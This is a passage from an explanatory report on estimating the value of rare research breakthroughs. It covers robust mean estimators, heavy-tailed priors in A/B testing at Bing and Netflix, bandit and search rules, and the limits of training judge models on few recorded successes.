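Robust estimators limit the influence of extreme results. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys the main ones and compares the error bounds they guarantee, where each bound holds except with probability δ. If we know only that the standard deviation σ is finite, the best general bound for an ordinary average of n results is σ/√(nδ). If δ is 1 in 1,000, that is about 32σ/√n, whereas for data from a bell curve it would be about 3.3σ/√n. Robust estimators replace the factor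 1/√δ with one that grows only like the square root of log(1/δ), so requiring high confidence increases the error bound much less.

**The truncated mean** counts results above a cutoff as 0, then averages all the results, including the zeros. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) gives a version in which the user supplies δ and an upper bound B on the average squared payoff. The cutoff for result number t is √(Bt/log(1/δ)). It rises with t, so later results can be larger without being set to 0.

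For the bold idea, B is 1,250. With δ = 5%, the cutoff is about 289 at trial 200 and reaches 500 only at trial 600, so the estimate after 200 trials is always 0, however many of the ideas were breakthroughs. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a related method that sets upper and lower limits from one half of the data, then averages the other half after moving values outside the limits to the nearest limit. At the same confidence, the upper limit is roughly the 27th largest value in the first half, which stays at 0 until the group has run about 11,000 trials in total.

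The median-of-means estimator divides the data into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Each block's average has at least a three-quarters chance of lying within two of its standard errors of the true mean. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the block averages are, and the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8).

If the group splits its 200 trials into 10 blocks of 20, each block has a 90% chance of containing no breakthrough. The median of the block averages is 0 in more than 99% of samples. Even with four breakthroughs, which would give an ordinary average of 10, the median is 0 because at least six blocks contain only failures. The median usually stays at 0 until each block has about 140 trials, enough to make a breakthrough in that block more likely than not.

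This result is consistent with the guarantee. For 10 blocks of 20 bold ideas, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 15.8 with a probability of at least 71%, and an estimate of 0 is only 2.5 from the truth. But that guarantee is too weak to help anyone choose between a mean of 2.5 and a payoff of 1.

**Catoni's estimator** reduces the influence of extreme values without discarding them. An ordinary average is the number y at which the differences between the results and y add up to zero. Olivier Catoni's method multiplies each difference by a scaling factor, then applies a function that is nearly a straight line for small values but grows only logarithmically for large ones. The estimate is the value of y at which these transformed differences add up to zero. Choosing the scaling factor requires an upper bound on the variance, so the method doesn't apply when the variance is infinite.

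This is the least damaging of the three for bold ideas. With the true variance and 95% confidence, one breakthrough in 200 trials gives an estimate of about 1.9, and two give about 3.7.

| Estimator | What the user must supply | Works with infinite variance | Estimate from 200 trials with one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | nothing | yes, with weak guarantees | 2.5 |
| Truncated mean | confidence level and a bound on the size of payoffs | yes | 0 |
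| Median-of-means | confidence level | yes | 0 |
| Catoni's estimator | confidence level and a bound on the variance | no | 1.9 |

When the group has seen no breakthrough, all four estimates are 0. Better formulas can't solve this problem, as a proof in Lugosi and Mendelson shows. The proof uses two distributions that almost always give 0. On rare occasions, one gives a large positive value and the other gives an equally large negative value. If these values are rare enough, samples from both distributions will often consist entirely of zeros. Any estimator must then give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one.

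*Optimality in Mean Estimation* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general version. For any distribution with a finite mean, the paper constructs a second that has a clearly different mean but that n samples can't reliably distinguish from the first. The second distribution makes no outcome more than twice as likely as the first does. For example, raising the success rate of bold ideas from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200 doubles their mean from 1.25 to 2.5. But 200 failures in a row would be unremarkable at either rate, with a probability of 61% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher.

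Robust estimators don't avoid the slow rate of the generalized central limit theorem either. Lugosi and Mendelson give matching upper and lower bounds for distributions with infinite variance. As the order of the moment assumed to be finite approaches the tail index, both bounds approach n^(−(1 − 1/α)). At α = 1.31, halving the error still takes about 19 times the data. Only information from outside the sample can reduce the amount of data needed, which is the idea behind Bayesian shrinkage.

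### Choosing repeatedly between kinds of ideas

A research group can divide its effort between kinds of ideas and adjust the split as results arrive, so it doesn't have to settle its estimates before acting. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. They measure failure by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

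A common strategy is to choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its estimated mean plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the learner tries an option more often, so the learner eventually returns to options it has neglected. Bubeck and colleagues keep this strategy but replace the ordinary average with a robust estimator. If every option has a finite variance, the strategy's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as it does for light-tailed rewards.

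With infinite variance the growth is still logarithmic, but small differences between options become much harder to detect. When the variance is finite, halving the difference between two options means trying the worse one about four times as often. At α = 1.31 the factor is again about 19. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this dependence. Their proof uses options that give a large prize very rarely and otherwise nothing, much like the bold idea.

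In the running example, the margin matters more than the estimate. The truncated mean of 200 bold ideas is 0, but its margin at 95% confidence is about 17. The upper bound is far above the safe payoff of 1, so the learner keeps trying bold ideas. Without the margin, it would switch to safe ideas and never collect the results that could correct its mistake.

These guarantees rest on assumptions that research doesn't fully meet. Rewards must be independent and come from fixed distributions, but the hit rates of automated research change with each new model. Calculating the margin also requires knowing a bound on the size of payoffs. A laboratory that has never seen a breakthrough has little basis for choosing that bound, and if it chooses one that is too low, the margin will be too small to keep bold ideas in use.

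### When the extreme values are real

Robust estimators work well when extreme values are errors, or when they are real but contribute little to the mean. Dang and colleagues describe the second case, in which a distribution has a very distant, very rare group of outcomes that produces most of the variance but only a tiny part of the mean. Ignoring that group makes the estimate more stable and adds almost no bias. Robust estimators also work well on symmetric distributions, because cutting equal tails from both sides does not move the centre. Research payoffs are rarely symmetric, and in the bold example the rare outcomes contribute the entire mean.

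Online businesses face a similar choice when they test changes to a website, since a few customers account for much of the revenue. Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, found a tail index between 1 and 2 for spending by eBay customers. The top 1% of buyers accounted for 28% of spending in their sample. Even with two million customers in each group, an ordinary comparison could only detect differences in average spending of about 7.5% or more, and most website changes have a smaller effect than that.

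Capping high values greatly reduced the error, but Wang and Burke were uneasy about it because the large purchases were genuine, and a cap can give a customer who spends a million dollars the same weight as one who spends a thousand. They also found that the best cap is higher when the true effect is larger, because the tail then contains more real information. A laboratory looking for breakthroughs is interested in the largest effects, so it should use the highest cap.

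Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) reduced the variance of a revenue measure at the social media company ShareChat by more than 99% (*Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*). They used past spending to separate the heaviest spenders from everyone else, then weighted the heaviest spenders by their share of all users, about 1 in 10,000. This measure is good at detecting broad changes but relatively insensitive to changes that affect only the heaviest spenders. They advise against using it when those customers are the target, and they show teams the ordinary average alongside it so that teams can see any disagreement. The method would be harder to apply to research, because a new idea has no equivalent of past spending to show in advance whether it belongs in the tail.

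Pokharna and colleagues also rejected averaging the logarithm of revenue plus one, because this changes the quantity being measured and can reverse the result. In the running example, the bold idea is two and a half times as valuable as the safe one. On the log scale, however, the bold idea averages about 0.03 and the safe idea scores about 0.69, so the bold idea appears about 22 times less valuable.

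Whether to use a robust estimator depends on where the extreme values come from, which can't be determined from their size alone. Suppose a logging fault adds 500 to the score of 1 in 200 safe ideas. The ordinary average tends towards 3.5, while the median-of-means with ten blocks of 20 is almost always 1, the correct value. The procedure removes these false breakthroughs in the same way it removes real ones, and scores containing either kind look almost identical.

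Repeating the experiments behind the largest scores can separate the two cases, as METR's repeated speedrun measurements did. Extreme results are so rare that a group that tries 200 bold ideas would have to repeat only about one experiment.

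## How far to trust a large result, and how many ideas to test

Repeating experiments costs money, so a laboratory also needs to know how much of a large first result to believe. That depends on how common large true effects are, and so does the choice between testing many ideas roughly and testing a few precisely. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) model both questions together in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, with companies that run A/B tests in mind. These tests show a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users and the old version to others.

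### Quality, noise and adoption

Each idea in the model has a true quality, which is the improvement it would bring if the company adopted it. The company doesn't know any idea's quality, but it knows the distribution of qualities, called the prior. A test on n users gives an estimate equal to the true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ/√n. The company divides a fixed number of users among its ideas, runs all the tests and then adopts as many ideas as it likes. Its payoff is the sum of the adopted ideas' true qualities. It loses almost nothing during the tests, because they are short compared with the time it will use a good idea.

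To decide, the company combines each result with the prior using Bayes' rule. This gives the posterior mean, which is the average true quality of ideas that would produce such a result. The company should adopt every idea whose posterior mean exceeds the cost of implementing it, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

In the running example, suppose a test measures the payoff of a bold idea with a standard error of 100, forty times the idea's average payoff. A failure is about 12 times as likely as a breakthrough to produce a result of 200, and failures are 199 times as common, so the posterior mean is only 0.2. A breakthrough is about 1,800 times as likely as a failure to produce a result of 400, which outweighs its rarity, and the posterior mean is 450. With a normal prior of the same mean and variance, the posterior means would be 24 and 47, which is far too high for the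 first result and about a tenth of the correct value for the second.

### Ordinary results and outliers

For a normal prior with mean M and standard deviation s, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give the standard formula:

posterior mean = θ × result + (1 − θ) × M, where θ = s²/(s² + σ²/n).

The factor θ depends on the test's precision but not on its result, so a normal prior moves every result the same fraction of the way towards the mean. This correction is called shrinkage.

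With a heavy-tailed prior, the fraction depends on the size of the result. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, illustrate this with numbers close to their estimates for Microsoft's search engine Bing. Their prior is a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails follow a power law. Its tail index, called the "degrees of freedom", is 1.31. The average idea makes Bing 0.0009% worse, and a typical test with 20 million users has a standard error of 0.0224%.

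Under this prior, about 1 idea in 100 has a true effect above two standard errors, while noise alone exceeds that level in about 1 test in 44, so a result of two standard errors is probably luck. About 1 idea in 330 has a true effect above five standard errors, but noise exceeds that level in only about 1 test in 3.5 million, so a result that large is probably not luck.

The next table compares this prior with a normal prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data. The first three estimates in the heavy-tailed column come from the adoption thresholds that Azevedo and colleagues report. The last uses an approximation for very large results, which reduces the result by (α + 1) times the squared standard error, divided by the result. This correction shrinks as the result grows.

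| Measured improvement | In standard errors | Estimate, heavy-tailed prior | Estimate, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.70 | about 0.142% | 0.059% |

The normal prior shrinks every result to about 40% of its original size. The heavy-tailed prior shrinks the second result to 19%, the third to 62% and the last to about 95%.

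The second column also shows how strict the company should be. The t-statistic (the result divided by its standard error) must reach 0.47 if implementation is free, 2.39 if it costs the equivalent of a 0.01% improvement, and 3.61 if it costs the equivalent of 0.05%. The usual one-sided 5% test requires about 1.64, which is too strict when implementation is free and too lenient when it costs even 0.01%. Raising the cost fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05%, raises the threshold by only about half, because the prior barely shrinks results that large.

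A yes-or-no verdict on significance discards how far the result exceeded the threshold. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* estimates that breakthroughs may be as rare as 1 in 500 Bing experiments. At that success rate, a statistically significant result has only a 3.1% chance of being real, compared with 89% if one idea in three works. The calculation is correct for a result known only to be significant. But a result of six or seven standard errors is much more believable than one that barely passes the test, and a judge model trained on pass-or-fail labels can't distinguish the two.

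The company has to estimate the prior from past tests. One method assumes a Student-t distribution and finds the mean, scale and tail index that best fit the results. Another, by Dominic Coey and Tom Cunningham, doesn't require choosing a distribution. It splits each test's users randomly into two halves and learns to predict the result in one half from the result in the other. A laboratory could do the same with repeated training runs, but it would need enough large results to learn how well such results repeat.

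### Why the dividing line is a tail index of 3

Giving a test more users makes it more precise but leaves fewer users for testing other ideas. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) use a short heuristic in *A/B Testing*, an early draft of the 2020 paper, to show how the tail index determines whether to run fewer, more precise tests or to test more ideas.

Suppose the company adopts only ideas that score at least 5 standard errors above average. It will then find almost every idea whose true quality is more than 7 standard errors above average, or about 7σ/√n. In a power-law tail, the density of ideas with quality δ is proportional to δ^(−(α+1)). Multiplying by δ and adding up all the ideas above the cutoff gives the value of a test with n users:

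f(n) ∝ ∫ δ^(−α) dδ, from 7σ/√n to infinity.

The integral is proportional to (σ/√n)^(−(α−1)), so f(n) grows in proportion to n^((α−1)/2). Its derivative, the marginal value of another user, is proportional to

n^((α−3)/2).

If α is below 3, the exponent is negative and the first few users are the most valuable, because even a rough test detects the largest effects, which account for most of the value. If α is above 3, the exponent is positive and the first users are worth almost nothing. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz reached this second conclusion in 1984. They reasoned that a small amount of information is too weak to change a decision, but their assumptions excluded heavy tails.

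Under the same heuristic, a company that divides N users equally among I ideas gets a total value of I × f(N/I), which is proportional to I^((3−α)/2). With α = 1.31, testing twice as many ideas with half as many users each increases the total by about 80%. With α = 4, it reduces the total by about 29%.

The full proof assumes that α is above 1 and that the average idea is harmful, and it adds a factor that changes very slowly with n. The result applies to small tests. In very large tests, the marginal value falls in proportion to 1/n² whatever the shape of the tail, because more data only helps decide on ideas whose true quality is close to zero, where a mistake makes little difference.

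A threshold of 3 includes many distributions with finite variance. The indices for film revenue and citations, about 1.5 and 2, are well below it. A log-normal tail gets thinner further out, so extremely rough tests would eventually have little value. But by the same heuristic, this would happen in the earlier patent example only at a cutoff that about one idea in 250 million would exceed. So it matters little for choosing the size of tests whether the patents follow a power law or a log-normal.

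### What the Bing experiments showed

The 2018 draft analyzed 1,466 of 1,505 Bing experiments, after removing some with engineering and design problems. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The middle half of the results spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the best idea improved the measure by 1.5%. According to people who worked on the product, a 1% improvement was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

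Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail index of 1.15 in the draft, below the 1.31 in their 2019 overview. They calculated that a test with 1 million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million, Bing's average. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would increase the gains by 18.49%, if the extra ideas were as good as the others. The newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper, in which the increase is 17.05% and the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of past gains.

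The rule for dividing users gives nearly the same increases without simulation. Raising 1.2 to the power (3 − α)/2 gives an increase of 18.4% when the index α is 1.15 and 16.7% when it is 1.31. The case for more tests therefore doesn't depend on the exact index, as long as it is well below 3.

The tail index depends on the measure. In the draft, three other short-term measures had indices between 0.8 and 1.3, but two measures of long-term engagement had indices near 4. The same set of ideas might therefore be best tested with many small tests under a short-term measure and a few large ones under a long-term measure. But the evidence that the long-term measures have thin tails is weak, because their results varied no more than noise alone would explain. Engineers cared more about long-term engagement but usually relied on short-term measures, because they could seldom detect a change in the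 long-term ones.

### Faults, interactions and other products

Treating outliers as real is safe only if the noise is normal, and faulty experiments can break this assumption. For example, redirecting only the users who see the new version of a website slows their page loads and biases the test against the change. Azevedo and colleagues warn that a few such errors could make normally distributed effects appear heavy-tailed. They removed every experiment that showed signs of a problem, such as unexpected differences in the number of users in each group, but some faults leave no such signs.

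A fault in a test does the most harm when it resembles the effect one hopes to find. Suppose 1 in 200 tests of bold ideas has a fault that adds 500 to the result. A result near 500 is then equally likely to be a breakthrough or a fault, and its posterior mean falls from almost 500 to about 250. If a second test also gives about 500, and faults occur independently, a breakthrough becomes about 199 times as likely as two faults. Noise can also be heavy-tailed without any fault, for example when a few customers account for much of the spending. Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) recommend aggressively truncating or down-weighting such data, in a study that includes tests on Amazon's supply chain. This is the opposite of leaving outliers alone, so a laboratory has to know how heavy the tails of its noise are, as well as those of its ideas.

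The model also assumes that two good ideas together are worth the sum of their separate gains. Technology companies often work this way, running tests in parallel and analysing each one separately. This assumption is less realistic for changes to a neural network. Gundlach and colleagues found that such changes can achieve much less together than their separate gains suggest. If later ideas partly repeat what earlier ones achieved, testing more of them helps less than the formula predicts.

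Azevedo and colleagues also caution against applying the Bing results elsewhere. Bing is a mature product, and a larger share of ideas seems to have detectable effects at less developed Microsoft products. Evidence for a tail index below 3 in AI research has to come from research outcomes.

### Many small tests without a heavy tail

Running many small tests can also make sense without a heavy tail. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues show that with a normal prior, the value of data rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Their example is a company with 1,000 business units, such as shops. An idea changes revenue by −5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and the noise for a single unit is 30%. If a test on all 1,000 units costs 1% of revenue, the best test of one idea uses 110 units. A standard power calculation, which sets the sample size so that the test will probably detect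 a chosen effect, gives 890, and a test that size would lose the company money on average. With other numbers, the power calculation could give too few units.

If the company had many such ideas and testing cost nothing, the best split under the formula would be about 27 tests with 37 units each. Their combined value would be about nine times that of one test with all 1,000 units. Very small tests are still wasteful, but once a test is large enough to change some decisions, additional units are worth more in a test of another idea.

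*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) found the same at Netflix. Using a normal prior fitted to past tests, it calculated that the best number of tests for a pool of 250 million users was several orders of magnitude above current practice. The underlying problem is that highly precise tests can waste data when ideas are plentiful, which *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-Rich Regime* (Schmit et al., 2019) calls the "paradox of power". The threshold of 3 therefore settles how many ideas to test only when data are very scarce.

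Costs and constraints can reduce the best number of tests:

- Fixed costs per test made the best number smaller in the Netflix calculations, though it remained several times current practice or more.
- If the company can adopt only one idea, it should test far fewer, because the winner of many noisy tests is often just the luckiest. A laboratory choosing one architecture for a large training run is in this position.
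- The average quality of ideas may fall when a company needs many more of them.

People may also change what they test in response to the policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, show that paying engineers a bonus for every launched feature can encourage them to test features they know to be weak, because some will pass by chance. Giving engineers a share of the long-term value fully solves this only if the company can also charge them for harmful launches, and employment contracts limit such charges. A laboratory that trains an idea generator can penalize it without that limit, but would first have to find out which of the rewarded ideas passed by chance.

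### A judge model as a filter

Many companies screen ideas before testing them, and a laboratory could use a judge model to do the same. In one area of Bing, human raters evaluated new versions offline, and about 20% of the ideas engineers had developed failed this screen. In a preliminary analysis, Azevedo and colleagues found that the ratings barely predicted later test results. The rejected ideas were therefore probably about as valuable as the accepted ones.

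Screening can also delay a breakthrough. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested combining the title of an advertisement with the first line of its text. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on such experiments, the idea received a low priority and went untested for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. It earned more than any other idea in Bing's history.

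The heuristic gives a standard for judging a filter. Suppose it passes a fraction q of all ideas and a fraction r of the outliers, and the laboratory uses the saved data to make the remaining tests larger. Each test receives 1/q times as much data and captures (1/q)^((α−1)/2) times as much value. The filter breaks even if

r = q^((α−1)/2).

| Tail index α | Outliers it must keep when it passes 50% of ideas | when it passes 20% | when it passes 5% |
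|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| 2 | 71% | 45% | 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 35% | 9% | 1% |

With Bing's tail index, a judge that rejects 80% of ideas must keep 78% of the outliers to match testing everything. With an index of 3, rejecting ideas at random would do as well as testing them all. Above 3, random rejection would do better, because a few large tests are then better than many small ones.

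The table assumes that a laboratory can make tests as small as it likes. But training runs have a minimum useful size, and a group that can do only 200 runs can't test 1,000 ideas. A judge that chooses which ideas to test is then useful if it does better than chance. In the running example, 1,000 bold ideas contain five breakthroughs on average, and a random selection of 200 contains one. A judge that selects 200 ideas and keeps 40% of the breakthroughs raises that average to two. If the judge has learned mainly from incremental successes and keeps only 10%, the average falls to 0.5, even if the judge ranks ordinary ideas very well.

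Running an A/B test on fewer users only adds noise, but testing an idea on a smaller model can also change its payoff, as it does for the Transformer. This change in payoff doesn't average out over repeated runs, so shrinkage can't correct for it. A laboratory that tests many ideas on small models would have to run some of them at several scales to see whether the gain grows.

### When the riskier idea should come first

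The economist Martin Weitzman studied a related problem in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes and knows the cost of opening each one and the distribution of its prize, but not the prize itself. The searcher opens the boxes one at a time and can stop at any point and keep the best prize found. Unlike in the model of Azevedo and colleagues, only one prize counts and opening a box reveals its exact value.

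Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value z, defined by

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where X is the prize and c the cost. This is the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box would be just worth its cost. The searcher should open boxes in order of reservation value, starting with the highest, and stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation values of all the unopened boxes.

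The definition ignores how far a prize falls below z, because the searcher can always keep something better. A box with a lower average prize can therefore be worth opening first. Suppose trying any idea costs 0.1, and a bold idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 500 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its average payoff is 0.5, half that of the safe idea. Its reservation value z satisfies (500 − z)/1,000 = 0.1, so z = 400. The safe idea's z is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

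A group that starts with the highest-average idea would try the safe one and stop with 0.9, because no remaining idea has an average above 1. A group that follows Weitzman's rule and has 100 such bold ideas would try them first until one succeeded, and use the safe idea only if they all failed. It would have about a 90% chance of finding no breakthrough, but its expected payoff after costs would be about 39. Rewarding the best of many attempts favours bold ideas for the same reason.

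To apply the rule, a judge model would have to estimate the chance of a very large payoff, not just the average payoff. In this example, the bold idea should come before the safe one only if its chance of success is above about 1 in 5,000. Outcomes are little help in estimating such a small probability, so even a laboratory with a thousand recorded failures couldn't be confident about which idea to try first.

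## What a shortage of breakthroughs does to a learner

A laboratory that can't estimate how often bold ideas succeed may still learn which ones are more promising. A judge model learns this by comparing past breakthroughs with past failures, so the number of recorded breakthroughs limits what it can learn and how well anyone can check the judge.

### Ten breakthroughs to test on

Suppose the laboratory has a fixed record of 10,000 bold ideas and their results. At a rate of 1 in 200, about 50 of them are breakthroughs. If the laboratory trains a judge on 80% of the record and tests it on the other 20%, the judge has about 40 breakthroughs to learn from and about 10 to be tested on.

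Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a judge that rejects every idea is right 99.5% of the time. Recall (the share of breakthroughs the judge finds) and the false positive rate (the share of failures it wrongly flags) are more informative. If the judge finds 7 of the 10 breakthroughs, its measured recall is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%, so another judge that finds 5 could easily be just as good. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points on either side would take about 80 breakthroughs, which would require about 16,000 bold ideas for testing alone.

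The false positive rate is much easier to measure. The same test set contains about 1,990 failures, so a measured rate of 10% is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

### Why a weak signal can still pay

Suppose the judge catches 80% of breakthroughs and wrongly flags 10% of the failures. Applied to 10,000 new bold ideas, it gives these results:

| | Breakthroughs | Failures | Chance of a breakthrough | Average payoff |
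|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1 in 26 | 19.3 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 1 in 900 | 0.6 |

The judge is wrong about 25 of every 26 ideas it flags, but testing only those ideas cuts the number of experiments per breakthrough from 200 to about 26. The judge also separates the bold ideas that are better than a safe idea, which has a payoff of 1, from those that are worse. Because it misses one breakthrough in five, the laboratory needs 250 ideas for each breakthrough it finds, up from 200, but ideas are easy to generate.

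A breakthrough is eight times as likely as a failure to get a flag (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that an idea is a breakthrough by eight, from 1:199 to 8:199. The benefit is therefore fairly robust to a poor estimate of recall. If the true recall were only 35%, the bottom of the earlier interval, about 1 in 58 flagged ideas would still be a breakthrough, compared with 1 in 200 of all ideas.

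By the same arithmetic, a judge can look far better in a published test than in use. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict from a paper alone whether a conference had accepted it, and tested them on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. In a balanced test like this, 89% of the flags raised by the judge in the table would be correct.

Some real signals are weak but useful in this way. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared authors' rankings of their own submissions with later citations. About 16.8% of the papers that authors ranked highly received more than 35 citations, compared with 6.8% of those they ranked low. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only authors' track records. Among 10,386 new papers, those with an author from a list of established researchers were twice as likely to reach the top tenth for early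 citations. A signal that doubled the odds of a breakthrough would cut 200 experiments to about 100. But well-known authors attract citations whatever they write, so part of this signal is probably fame, which wouldn't help an experiment succeed.

### Reweighting, resampling and their limits

A model trained on an unbalanced record tends to predict the common outcome too often. Konan and colleagues saw this even with conference decisions, where acceptances are far more common than 1 in 200. When they trained a text model on the natural mix of decisions from the ICLR conference, its recall was 34.5 points lower for accepted papers than for rejected ones. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers reduced the gap to 6.6 points. When they instead kept the natural mix and adjusted the model's threshold for acceptance, recall was 27.9 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected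 ones.

The two standard ways to balance a record are reweighting and resampling. Reweighting makes each error on a breakthrough count more during training, for example 199 times as much as an error on a failure. Resampling changes the record by discarding failures or copying breakthroughs.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, analysed how much such methods can achieve. Logistic regression gives each idea a score α + βx, where x stands for the idea's measured features, β for their weights and α for a baseline (unrelated to the tail index). It then converts the score into a probability:

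P(breakthrough) = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + βx))).

With common outcomes, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the whole record. Wang proved that with rare outcomes it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of positives. The judge would therefore learn almost nothing from another 10,000 failures. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to models whose scores are not simple weighted sums.

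Discarding most of the failures therefore loses little precision. If the features have only weak effects, Wang's formulas imply that keeping ten failures for each breakthrough raises the variance of the estimated weights by about 10%, while keeping only one doubles it. Copying breakthroughs adds computation but no information, and it can make the estimates worse. If the number of copies is random, some breakthroughs count more than others by chance. With an average of one extra copy per breakthrough, this raises the variance by 25%.

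Balancing also distorts the probabilities. In a 2001 paper on rare events such as wars, the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng showed how to correct them. One of their methods adjusts the baseline α to reflect the true rate and leaves the weights unchanged. If the judge trained on equal numbers of breakthroughs and failures, a score of 90% means odds of 9:1 in the balanced record. The true odds are 199 times lower, which gives a probability of about 4.3%.

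King and Zeng's other correction is for small samples, in which logistic regression tends to underestimate the chance of a rare event. With 40 breakthroughs and no features in the model, the estimate is too low by about 1% of its value, while the random error is about 16%. Adding features increases the bias, but the random error remains after the bias is corrected.

None of these methods can add types of breakthrough that are missing from the training data. Logistic regression assumes that the same weights apply to every breakthrough, and a larger model can learn separate patterns only for the types it has seen. If 30 of the 40 training examples are new architectures and none is a new way of filtering data, reweighting makes the judge more sensitive to new architectures but doesn't help it recognize better ways of filtering data.

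The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives the chance that the next breakthrough will be of a type missing from the record. This chance is roughly the share of recorded breakthroughs that are the only example of their type. If 12 of the 40 are the only example of their type, the chance is about 30%. The number of positives can also overstate the evidence, since ten papers that extend one breakthrough are closer to one example than to ten.

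### When a breakthrough changes the field

A laboratory could collect more breakthroughs by going further back in time, but older ones may be poor guides to which ideas will succeed now. Once the Transformer replaced the LSTM, proposals to improve LSTMs lost most of their value, and so did what a judge had learned about them. King and Zeng's baseline correction can adjust for a change in how often ideas succeed, but if the features that predict success change, the judge needs new breakthroughs to learn from.

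Judgement about ordinary papers seems to lose accuracy slowly. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model to predict a paper's citations over one to five years from its title, abstract and date. Its rankings were about equally good for test years up to 2019 and then got worse. The decline came from physics and mathematics, whose share of new papers had shrunk, while performance in computer science remained stable. The judge built by Tong and colleagues was about as accurate on papers from 2025 as on papers from its training period.

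There is some evidence that current knowledge matters more for predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, training on the same past results helped GPT-4.1 much more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in 2021. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo's older knowledge was partly responsible, although the model is also weaker in general.

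These averages are a poor measure of how well a judge recognises breakthroughs. If 1 in 200 ideas in a test is a breakthrough, a judge could go from recognising all the breakthroughs to recognising none while its overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

### Recognition that comes late

Some breakthroughs look like failures when someone compiles the record. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that papers combining earlier work in new ways were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but received fewer citations in their first years. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured the novelty of over two million papers by the perplexity of their abstracts, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Within the most prestigious journals,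 papers with higher perplexity also received fewer early citations.

The damage from late recognition depends on which breakthroughs are recognised late. Suppose half of the 50 have not yet been recognised. If these resemble the others, the main effect is a smaller sample, which increases the error in the judge's weights by about 40%. The 25 mislabelled ideas are too few among nearly 10,000 failures to matter much. But if the late ones are mostly the more novel ideas, the record will understate the value of novelty, and collecting more data in the same way will reduce the judge's uncertainty without correcting that error.

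Waiting longer to count citations gives better labels, but it also means learning from older papers. Li and Jacobson's model predicted five-year citations better than one-year citations, probably because early counts are noisy. But when they tested it on papers from 2021, the only training papers with complete five-year counts were from 2013 to 2015, before the Transformer existed. They partly avoided this problem by training on several citation periods at once, so they could use newer papers' counts from their first one to four years.

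### Remembering famous successes

Judge models built on language models have a further problem because their training data may include how an idea turned out. Any recent language model was trained on many accounts of the Transformer's success, so a high rating for that idea is no evidence of research judgment.

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, measured this kind of memory with multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. Across 17 models, better-remembered papers tended to have more citations, but the correlation was only about 0.15. It was slightly stronger, at 0.19, for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models were trained. A model can therefore pick up signs of a paper's later success, perhaps from online discussion, before the citations appear.

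A model can recognise a paper without recalling its outcome. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of their test papers, but the decisions it reported from memory were no more accurate than chance after they corrected for its tendency to answer "accept". It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on the others. This may not hold for famous methods, because their success is more widely known than conference decisions are.

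Researchers have tried several ways to keep memory out of their tests:

- **Removing the results.** *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* gives the judge descriptions without outcomes and argues that a model is unlikely to have memorised how two particular ideas compare on one benchmark. This is plausible for obscure ideas. But a model that knows one of the two became standard practice can guess the answer without remembering any scores.
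- **Dropping remembered papers.** In *Priced Guidance* (2026), models received only a paper's title and had to describe its problem, method and findings. The researchers excluded any paper that one of the models could describe well, which left 87 for the main test. Since models remember famous papers best, this method probably removes breakthroughs first.
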